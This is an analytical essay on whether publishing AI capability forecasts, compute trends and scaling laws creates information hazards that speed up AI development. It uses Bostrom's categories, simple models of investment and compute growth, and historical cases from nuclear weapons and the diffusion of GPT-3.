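# Information Hazards in Publishing AI Capability Forecasts and Trend Research

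## What an information hazard is and what AI forecasters publish

AI forecasting is the study of how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and when it will reach particular abilities. Some forecasters publish timelines, which are forecasts (usually probability distributions) of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Others do trend research, in which they measure quantities such as computing power, cost and task performance and project them forward. The field was small until recently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) identified only 32 experts to invite to a survey on the field's research priorities, and 15 of them answered.

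A few organisations produce much of the best-known work. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the computing power, electricity and data behind AI systems. Its *AI scaling* page offers a public database of over 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. METR, a nonprofit, tests what AI systems can do on their own and how long a task they can manage. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes timelines and scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute collects and compares probabilities from subject experts and from people with strong forecasting records. AI Impacts surveys machine learning researchers about when they expect various milestones, and has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. Government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute test new models and report how their abilities change. The laboratories that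 build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish research on scaling and warnings about their own systems.

Most of this work is meant to help people prepare, but forecasters have worried for some time that it might also hasten what it describes. Participants in the 2020 survey rated research questions from 1 to 5. The question of what information hazards AI forecasts carry, and how to guard and release forecasting data, got a mean of 4.17 for importance. That put it in the top ten (the highest score was 4.62, for how to validate forecasts). Just ten people rated it, so the score shows only that a small group was concerned. The agenda that came out of the survey did not develop the question much further, and its proposals on dissemination deal with scenario planning and how to communicate probabilities.

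### Bostrom's definition

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, when that information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues these hazards but does not estimate how common or serious the harms are. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers.

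Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* clarifies the definition in two ways. First, a risk counts even if no harm ever follows, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Second, "potential information hazard" is the better label when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Applying the full label to all of biology, or to all of AI forecasting, doesn't help. Anyone who calls forecasting work an information hazard has to identify the publication and explain how it could lead to harm.

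Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the format in which information is transmitted, and five of his formats matter for forecasting. The simplest is the data hazard, in which the danger comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in forecasting is a row in a database like the one Epoch AI's *AI Models* page describes. The row lists a model's parameter count, dataset size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it). It is far from a bomb blueprint because it contains no code or training data.

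An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without detailed information. Bostrom's example is the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. In AI forecasting, an example is the claim that models improve fairly reliably as their training compute grows. A company with money and good engineers can act on that claim without seeing a formula.

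Attention hazards arise when someone points to ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm faces countless possible methods, and an expert discussion of the most worrying ones shortens the list. Forecasts could create the same kind of hazard. In the discussion under *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter credits empirically grounded forecasts with bringing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and its risks to the attention of governments that would otherwise be focused on other things. The commenter means this as praise, but the attention would become a hazard if some of those who took notice decided to build AGI.

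Not everyone agrees that public information can still be hazardous. Nonlinear, an incubator for charitable projects, published reading notes that summarise the opposite view, that discussing public knowledge is not an information hazard, with AI risk as the example. One of Nonlinear's annotators objected that public knowledge comes in degrees, and that the blanket rule makes it too easy to excuse a disclosure. The same notes mention poisoned Tylenol capsules. Anyone could have tampered with the painkiller for years, yet the cases came all at once, after publicity. Bostrom seems to be right that the definition can include public information, though how much attention adds to the hazard in any given case is an empirical question.

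Template hazards come from examples that others copy, such as a firm's processes or its way of organising work. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that prioritises AI research over other uses of its AI agents. A rival could copy that strategy. Signalling hazards come from what a message reveals about its sender. A laboratory that warns of a dangerous ability in its next model also reveals something about how strong the model is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes that test results often correlate with a model's overall capability, so a competitor who sees them may conclude that it is falling behind.

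### Can a forecast be "true information"?

Bostrom excludes false information from his definition because he considers many of its harms obvious. Forecasts are hard to classify under this definition because nobody can confirm or refute a claim such as "AI will match human experts by 2030" when it is published. If the forecaster gives it a probability of 30%, neither outcome proves the forecast wrong, and only a long run of such forecasts would expose bad judgement. A forecast that turns out wrong can still influence investment. An investor who believes the 2030 date may pay for a data centre that remains after the date has passed.

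One way to fit forecasts into a definition limited to true information is to treat them as reports of what forecasters expect. Someone who reads that a group of forecasters expects a certain capability by 2030 has learned something true about the forecasters, whatever happens in 2030. Such information can still cause harm through what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, in which information leads someone astray because it interacts with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. In his example, Bob takes every word of a scripture as true and binding but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. Whoever tells him about the command speaks the truth and harms him. An investor who defers too readily to a forecaster is in a similar position. But if forecasts qualify as true information in this way, so does any falsehood once somebody accurately reports who said it, and the restriction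 to true information no longer excludes anything.

A different repair is to look at the facts behind the forecast, such as test scores and compute records, which are already true or false. But many of these are estimates too, true only to within a margin that can be wide. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* page labels its records "Confident" when they are accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a factor of 30 is a little over two years of growth.

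Some beliefs about what other people will do come true because people hold them, a point Bostrom touches on when he discusses social norms. Similarly, a forecast would come true because it was published if it attracted enough investment to make the predicted date correct.

It therefore seems best not to rely heavily on the word "true". An honest forecast can draw attention or money in the same way whether it later proves right or wrong, and Convergence Analysis already counts a risk before the outcome is known. Truth does matter when choosing a remedy. A mistaken forecast calls for correction, and Bostrom suggests that when partial information creates the danger, the best response may be to supply more information. If the forecast is accurate, correction can't help, and the forecaster can only decide whether to publish, when, and in how much detail.

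### Five kinds of publication

The publications differ a good deal in how much a developer can learn from them about how to proceed, and are ordered below from least to most.

Timelines rank lowest. *AI 2027* presents one as a story in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers during 2027. A developer who reads only the date learns that some informed people think success is close, but not how to achieve it. The date is also the least reliable part. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have added that the first one would be ready in six years. A timeline ranks higher when it includes detailed technical reasons, because those may name the research path that the forecaster expects to work.

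Warnings that a dangerous capability is near come next. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its safety framework, meaning roughly that they could help a novice create known biological threats. A developer learns from such a warning which ability is coming, about how soon, and that people with inside knowledge take it seriously. How much more the developer learns depends on what the publisher attaches. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists test datasets among the hazardous materials, since someone could train a model on them. It also lists elicitation techniques, which are the prompts and extra training that bring out abilities a model does not show by default. A warning published with all of these materials would rank near the top.

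Measured capability trends give developers a target. The best-known example is METR's time-horizon graph, first published in March 2025, which plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The graph shows a developer which sort of ability has been improving and how far behind its own model is, but not how to catch up.

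A developer can learn from compute data how much computation and money its competitors use. Epoch AI's figures from mid-2026 list xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A later Epoch estimate puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer can use such figures to work out roughly how much money it needs to compete, but not how to spend it well.

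Scaling laws go some way towards filling that gap, which is why they belong at the top. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data or its training compute. In 2020 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI and with Jared Kaplan as first author, showed that a language model's loss (a measure of its error in predicting the next piece of text) falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. In its simplest form the curve is a power law:

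L = a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A developer can fit the constants on small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a far larger one before paying to train it. Fuller versions of the formula also help developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more training text, which is close to engineering advice.

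*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that scaling laws reliably predict training loss, but that the loss does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Larger models even did worse on some tasks, although further scaling overturned some of those findings. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) tries to explain why task performance is hard to predict. It acknowledges that better prediction could "accelerate unsafe development practices", but also expects it to inform safety measures and governance. Both could happen, since regulators and developers would be using the same forecasts.

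### Three routes to harm

A publication could do harm by drawing attention, by proving feasibility or by giving instructions. Bostrom's formats cover all three, but he includes proof of feasibility in idea hazard. Proof of feasibility deserves its own category because it affects a different reader.

A forecast may draw the attention of people who had not thought about powerful AI, or had thought it too remote to spend money on. It may move the subject up their list of priorities without telling them anything secret. These people need not mean harm. The research that Nonlinear summarises separates "bad" from "careless" actors, and a company that builds a risky system in good faith counts as careless.

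Proof that a project is feasible influences people who have considered it and doubt that it can succeed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* repeats a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible, and warns that published test results could similarly spur investment in new weapons programmes. A forecast timeline can only give reasons to think that something will be feasible, while a measurement of an existing system shows that it already is, though the developer who released the system may have already shown this.

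Instructions help people who are already convinced but don't know how to proceed, and they can be very short. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) counts "capability keys" as hazardous information. These are techniques that draw unexpected abilities out of a model without much more compute. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, fits this description. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much the technique improved performance, and from then on anyone with access to a similar model could try it.

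## How a forecast could speed up the development it describes

A forecast that only draws attention gives a developer neither proof that a system will work nor instructions for building one. It can still do harm if the attention turns into money, staff or political support for building powerful AI. Set out in full, the argument that a particular forecast is an attention hazard has five premises:

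1. Because of the publication, someone notices powerful AI or believes in it more strongly.
2. That person can move resources, or persuade people who can.
3. The resources speed up dangerous work more than protective work.
4. The lost time matters.
5. The benefits of publishing do not outweigh the harm.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all five are true at only about one in three, which is still high enough to take seriously.

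### The argument, premise by premise

A forecast's counterfactual effect on belief is how much more people believe in a trend than they would have without the forecast. An investor who would have learned the same thing a week later from a product launch has gained very little from the forecast. Many investors may have known about the trend for years. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, told TIME that people realised around 2010 that bigger models did not bring diminishing returns. But The Economist, in a June 2022 briefing on large models, describes a widespread belief in diminishing returns that lasted until experience with models like Google's BERT, from about 2018, showed the reverse. If both accounts are roughly right, some people took eight years longer than others to accept the same fact, and a clear chart could have changed their minds sooner.

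A forecast can also lower expectations. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that the growth in computing power used for AI could not continue for long, which gave investors who believed them a reason to spend less. The argument that forecasts speed up development therefore applies only to publications that make readers more optimistic about building powerful AI.

Most readers of a forecast have no data centres to expand, and those who do face physical limits. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a tight supply of computing power and a rise of about 30% this year in the hourly price of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. When supply is tight, part of any new spending raises prices instead of adding chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. One counterargument is that high prices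 encourage suppliers to expand, so the spending still speeds up development, but later. Companies can also take chips from other uses. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving plenty to redirect.

If a forecast does move money, some of it may go to protective work, because forecasts can alarm people as well as excite them. Protective work starts from such a small base that modest sums go far. A philanthropist who read a worrying forecast and gave ten million dollars to safety research could support a substantial organisation. For comparison, Epoch AI raised over ten million dollars in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). Ten million dollars would add about a thousandth of one percent to this year's spending on AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI expects to approach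 $1 trillion at an annual rate.

Protection requires political support as well as money, however. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered what people might ask for if they believed in short timelines. One option was compulsory third-party testing before a model's release. Clark called this extremely costly and warned of a backlash like the one in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian AI bill. An investor who believes the same timeline can act on it without persuading a legislature. Attention therefore plausibly helps developers first, even if it eventually helps regulators too.

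How much the lost time matters depends on what people would have done with it. A few days may make no difference to a research project, while an extra year could let a government pass a law. Some people would welcome the acceleration because medical and economic benefits would arrive sooner. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* raises the further objection that delay can create an "overhang". If companies spent billions on language models but only millions on agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), a small later investment could cause a sudden jump in ability. Earlier spending might then be safer because progress would be more gradual. This reply to the attention-hazard argument works only while a small investment could still bring a large improvement. Epoch AI reports explosive growth in demand for coding and agentic tasks in 2026, so the gap in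 spending on agents has probably narrowed.

Publishing a forecast also has benefits. Researchers can choose better projects when they know what to expect, and outsiders can find mistakes in a forecast only if its author shows them the reasoning. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a formal model in which more information about rivals could ease a race or intensify it. A forecaster can get some of these benefits by sharing the work privately with people who would use it well, but then loses public criticism and the common knowledge that helps people coordinate.

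The more new information a forecast contains, the more harm and benefit its publication tends to bring, because a chart that is new to regulators may also be new to investors. Some defenders of publication say that a forecast adds little to what AI companies already know but is valuable to everyone else. They can often support this claim, since the companies train the models and see the results first. The defence is weaker when the readers are smaller firms, or governments considering building AI themselves.

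### What forecasters predicted about GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to forecast how publicity affects AI development. It was worried about what its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls "acceleration risk", meaning that racing between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch, such as its date, the communications strategy and the way the model was commercialised, would affect concrete indicators of this risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, was one of the four people credited with the acceleration forecasting.

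The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter communications strategy than the one for GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent deployments had shown the limits of quiet publicity, particularly when a model has new abilities that people can easily use. It didn't name those deployments, but ChatGPT had come out less than four months earlier. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's most likely international effect was to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

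OpenAI said acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before the launch. It launched without waiting the further six months, and the report gives no reason.

OpenAI published too little for anyone to check the exercise. It gave no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a quieter launch to make a difference of a day or a year. It also did not list the questions or the indicators, say how many forecasters took part, or explain how it combined their answers. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental". The exercise therefore shows that some forecasters with good records expected publicity to matter, but not how large an effect they expected.

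Judgments about how to publicize GPT-4 concerned a product that people could try for themselves. If its abilities were going to attract attention however quietly OpenAI announced them, quiet publicity could achieve little. A forecast may have no product to attract attention, so staying quiet about it could work better, though a forecast without a product is also easier to ignore.

Acceleration is hard to define, even without considering publicity. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029 (METR, 2025). Despite careful definitions, METR found signs that some participants had interpreted the terms differently. Any repeat of OpenAI's exercise would need indicators that forecasters understand in the same way and published numbers to compare with later events.

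### An illustration: how many days could extra compute save?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration, not an estimate of any real forecast's effect. Suppose training compute multiplies by g every year, and a milestone requires M times today's compute. The wait in years is

T = ln(M) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year, a milestone that needs 100 times today's compute is about 2.86 years away.

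Now suppose a forecast attracts investment that raises compute by a fraction r once, after which growth continues at the old rate from the higher level. The milestone arrives earlier by

ln(1 + r) / ln(g)

years. For a 1% rise this is ln(1.01)/ln(5), or about 2.3 days. A 10% rise brings the milestone forward by about 22 days. M has dropped out of the formula, so a one-off rise saves the same number of days whether the milestone is near or far.

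Unlike a one-off rise, a lasting increase in the growth rate moves compute further above its old path each year. If the forecast raises annual growth from 5x to 5.5x, compute is 10% above its old path after one year, which matches the larger one-off rise, and 21% above after two. The milestone at 100 times today's compute arrives about 58 days sooner, and one at 10,000 times would arrive about 117 days sooner.

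Faster growth also shortens the time between milestones. Suppose a model shows the first signs of a dangerous ability, which becomes serious in a model trained with 100 times as much compute. A one-off rise before the first signs makes both models arrive earlier but leaves the interval between them unchanged. The faster growth rate shortens that interval by 58 days, so safety researchers have less time to study a real example of the problem before it becomes serious.

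Even the figures for a one-off rise may overstate the effect of a single investment. Extra chips that add 1% to this year's compute will make up only 0.2% of next year's total, which is five times as large. The investment saves the full 2.3 days only if later spending grows in proportion from the higher starting point.

The fivefold growth rate still matches the latest figure in Epoch AI's dashboard, which has a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. It is an uncertain guide to the future because Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Developers have also been increasing compute partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing more slowly, by 2.5x a year. The table repeats the calculation for these rates.

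| Annual growth in training compute | Days saved by a one-off 1% rise | Days saved by a one-off 10% rise | Days saved by raising the growth factor by 10%, for a milestone 100 times away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5x | 4.0 | 38 | 173 |
| 4x | 2.6 | 25 | 78 |
| 5x | 2.3 | 22 | 58 |
| 6x | 2.0 | 19 | 47 |

The same percentage boost saves more time when growth is slow. So if the present boom fades, an optimistic forecast could matter more, provided investors still respond to it.

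A 1% rise would require $10 billion in a trillion-dollar build-out. A smaller sum might be enough if it all went to one leading developer. Epoch AI cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 1% of that is $500 million. Either sum is a lot to attribute to one publication. The larger effects in the table would require a forecast, or a body of forecasting work, to change what developers are willing to spend year after year.

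The calculation leaves out important factors. Extra compute may not move the frontier at all if it goes to a follower, a developer that reproduces what others have already shown. Extra talent and better algorithms could move the frontier without more compute. The days in the table therefore show how sensitive one measure of progress is to investment, but they are not an upper limit on the harm from attention.

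### "The blessings of scale"

Epoch AI, then called Epoch, faced the attention-hazard argument almost as soon as it launched. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2022 and mentioned that The Economist had featured the team's study of training compute. Two days later a commenter using the name ofer pointed out that the magazine had titled its article "The blessings of scale". Ofer accepted that publishing analyses of AI's future could be extremely beneficial, but worried that it could also get people "more hyped about scaling up ML [machine learning] models". Ofer did not claim that the article had done net harm, and asked how Epoch decided what to work on and how to communicate it.

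Sevilla replied that talk about scaling was unlikely to push major companies to invest much more, because "there are already huge incentives". He thought people working on AI safety would benefit from seeing the best guesses of those who had studied the subject longest. He accepted that Epoch had a responsibility to consider how its work might cause harm, but argued that the AI safety community had become too reluctant to discuss these matters openly.

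The chart only plotted the estimated computing resources behind selected AI systems since 1950. The Economist chose the heading "The blessings of scale". The magazine also reported that American venture capitalists had invested a record $115 billion in AI companies the year before, and that Nvidia executives were already talking about models that would cost $1 billion to train. The briefing credits OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with revealing that these models work better the bigger they get. It also warned about bias, concentrated power and models "going rogue". A reader who decided to invest after finishing the article had plenty of reasons besides Epoch's data. Even so, the heading shows how little control researchers have over the tone others use to present their work.

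Spending since then can support either side of the exchange. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 alone, which is odd if large firms already had all the incentive they needed in 2022. Companies evidently could still change their minds about how much AI was worth. But Epoch AI attributes the boom to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched five months after Sevilla's reply. That fits his narrower claim that talk about scaling would not influence large firms much, since they responded to a successful product.

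His answer looks stronger for large firms today, because they can look at their own customers and revenue when they decide what to spend. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a result like that probably persuades a board more than an outside chart. One more publication also adds little to the existing enthusiasm about AI.

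The answer is less convincing for the people who may have to pay for the next stage. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips and data centres now consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the build-out, and sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If those companies need more outside money, lenders and governments will have to judge whether further scaling is worth paying for. They have less direct experience of the models than developers do, so they have more reason to rely on published forecasts. Their decisions could also affect the growth rate, which the calculation suggests matters more than a one-off sum.

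## Knowing that something can be done: demonstrations and imitation

The demonstration effect is the encouragement that imitators get from learning that something can be done, even if they don't learn how. This knowledge removes most of the risk of spending years on something impossible, which makes a budget easier to justify. It also narrows the search a little, because researchers whose first method fails know that some other method works. Lenders and governments deciding whether to pay for more AI would learn more from a working system than from a forecast.

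### What proof of feasibility is worth

Suppose a company is considering a project that costs $1 billion. Success would be worth $3 billion and failure nothing. If p is the probability of success, the expected profit in billions of dollars is

3p − 1

The company puts p at 20%, so it expects to lose $400 million and turns the project down. Then a rival announces that its own version works. The company raises p to 95%, leaving a 5% chance that it fails where the rival succeeded, and now expects a profit of $1.85 billion.

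The announcement changes the decision because it raises the company's estimated chance of success from 20% to 95%, and the project breaks even at one in three. If success were worth $10 billion, the company would have gone ahead at 20%, and the rival's success could only have affected its speed or spending. A demonstration therefore changes little for developers who already thought the gamble worthwhile.

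The rival's success may also change how much the second company stands to gain. If customers stay with whoever arrives first, the second company's product might be worth only $1 billion, and even with a 95% chance of success the company would expect to lose $50 million. Weapons tend to become more valuable after a rival succeeds, since a country has more reason to want a bomb when its enemy has one.

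Knowing which method worked helps a developer more than knowing only that the result is possible. If there are five plausible methods, each costs $200 million to try and only one works, a developer that picks at random will need three attempts on average, at a cost of $600 million. A hint that identifies the right method saves it an average of $400 million.

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The atomic bomb is the usual historical example of a demonstration effect. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* (2023) that until August 1945 it was an open question whether anyone could build one. Stalin already had a small nuclear project, and during the war its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, pleaded with the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, for more support. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and made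 the bomb a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books that Kurchatov could then have anything he asked for.

The timing suggests a large demonstration effect, but other things had changed as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, so Kurchatov probably didn't need Hiroshima to convince him that a bomb would work. The war was ending, which freed people and factories. Stalin also feared that the United States would use its monopoly to impose a postwar settlement, and he might have ordered a crash programme for that reason even if he had never doubted the physics.

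The hydrogen bomb is a cleaner case because Soviet designers learned so little from the Americans about how to build it. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) summarises evidence from Russian archives that intelligence about American work first aroused Soviet interest. But the early designs that Fuchs passed on did not work, and Soviet scientists struggled with one of them until early 1954. They also learned nothing of interest from the American test of November 1952, but it made their effort more urgent. President Truman's decision to develop the weapon had done the same in January 1950, when neither country had a workable design. News of a rival's intentions can evidently spur an imitator, although here too the reason may have been fear more than confidence that the bomb could be built.

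The United States also published some guidance. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it became known, described the main laboratories, the production sites and the basic physics, but Smyth warned in the preface that secrecy had made him omit many interesting developments. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was willing to reveal which ways of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how, because he thought people could easily learn that much from newspapers. Some critics replied that this outline was exactly what a newcomer would need.

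The physicist Frank von Hippel thinks other countries found the Smyth report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Peierls believed that the report, along with the secret information they had, helped Soviet scientists choose among the possible routes. In the example with five methods, they would have learned which ones to try first. The design of the first Soviet bomb came from spies, not from the report.

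Even with all this help, the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme to its first test in August 1949, about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken. Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb faster than the Americans did. Soviet engineers had to build an industry in a ruined country, and Groves had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. Without help, the Soviets might have taken far longer. Still, proof that a bomb was possible probably did more to make serious work start earlier than to make it go faster.

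### What Flerov learned from silence

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out that the Americans had a secret project because they had stopped publishing on nuclear physics. Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was by then a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that some recent foreign journals happened to reach him. He could find no new American papers on nuclear physics. Physicists in the United States were withholding them, a policy Leo Szilard had campaigned for. That April, Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

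A small calculation shows why the silence was informative. Suppose Flerov began by giving a 20% chance to a secret American project. Such a project would almost certainly have emptied the journals of nuclear papers, while without one there was perhaps a 10% chance of such a gap. After seeing the gap, he should have put the chance of a project at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

Flerov could make this inference only because American physicists had been publishing often on fission until then, so the lack of new papers was noticeable.

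It is less clear whether his letter changed anything. Peierls doubted that the letter alone would have been enough, because Soviet intelligence had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible.

The Smyth Report later provided a smaller example of revealing a secret by removing it. The first edition disclosed that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of fission suppress the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford from operating. Someone cut this sentence from the Princeton edition that followed. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it word for word in the Russian translation, although the translators claimed to have worked from the Princeton text. They had evidently looked at both editions, and anyone who compared the two could see that the Americans regretted publishing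 the sentence.

AI forecasters and developers face the same difficulty if they withhold something they usually publish. A group that has released test results for every major model invites guesses when it skips one. It would reveal less if it had always published irregularly, or had announced in advance which kinds of results it would withhold. Withholding a result also reveals less when everyone does it, because a competitor can't infer much from one more unpublished result.

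### The copying of GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. In 2022, Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities studied how similar models spread to other developers. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, dates the first model better than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came in May 2022.

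DeepMind and Google already had the computing power, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they seemed to be held back because they did not realise how useful such models were and how predictably they would improve with size. Most other developers lacked computing power above all, and then expertise. If that is right, GPT-3's demonstration effect should have been strongest on the companies closest behind OpenAI.

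Meta clearly learned from GPT-3, since it set out to copy the model. GPT-3's influence on DeepMind is harder to judge. Seven months would have been long enough for DeepMind to start from nothing, because Meta's project produced a trained model in only 78 days. But Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Apparently DeepMind was already doing this work, and GPT-3 sped it up.

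Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up this work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. His starting point was an estimate that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected. That figure is a weighted average of three very different answers:

- Extending the average trend in training compute put a model of GPT-3's size 25 months after its actual publication. Cottier gave this 30% of the weight.
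- Allowing for the fact that many models use about ten times the trend's compute put it only two months after. This got 50%.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This got 20%.

Based on the second method alone, a rival might have trained something similar by the end of the summer. The six-month estimate is useful mainly because nobody else seems to have tried to work out the counterfactual in such detail, and its wide interval is justified.

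Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from the paper, from the publicity afterwards or from inside knowledge. The paper attracted little notice at first. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and did not publish the usual blog post about it. Interest rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples on Twitter of what GPT-3 could do, such as writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that made similar models easier to develop or more likely to be developed. If a paper of test scores persuaded fewer people than a few good examples on Twitter, a chart of abilities that no model has yet would probably persuade even fewer.

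### Shorter lags since GPT-3

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to reason, but the company hid the full reasoning from users and didn't publish the details of its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model that November. In January 2025, four months after o1, it released DeepSeek-R1, along with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a description of its method.

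In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, so it didn't need to get the algorithm from OpenAI. But seeing o1's performance could have convinced the company that the algorithm was worth using in a much larger training run. The best evidence would be internal records from before September 2024 showing whether DeepSeek had already planned such a run and set aside chips for it. Its public description of R1 is less helpful because the researchers wrote it after seeing what o1 could do.

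In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced strong results in cybersecurity within weeks of each other. A lag this short suggests that both companies were already working towards the same ability, though people often take short lags as a sign of rapid imitation. Meta needed 33 days just for the final training of OPT-175B, a far smaller model. OpenAI could hardly have seen Anthropic's results, decided to match them and trained a new model in that time.

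The announcement of Mythos Preview could still have influenced which tests OpenAI ran or how prominently it reported the results. OpenAI might also have heard about the model before then. At least two people at leading laboratories told Cottier that information about unpublished models sometimes leaks. To rule that out, an investigator would want to know when OpenAI chose its training data and tests for cybersecurity, and what its staff had heard by then.

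### Falling costs bring followers anyway

Some followers would catch up eventually even if nobody had shown them a working system, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the fall to cheaper computation and to better algorithms, which need less of it. In the extended version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as

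p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money a developer invests in training compute, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year. A company spending $1,000 in 2021 could therefore aim well beyond the 2017 result.

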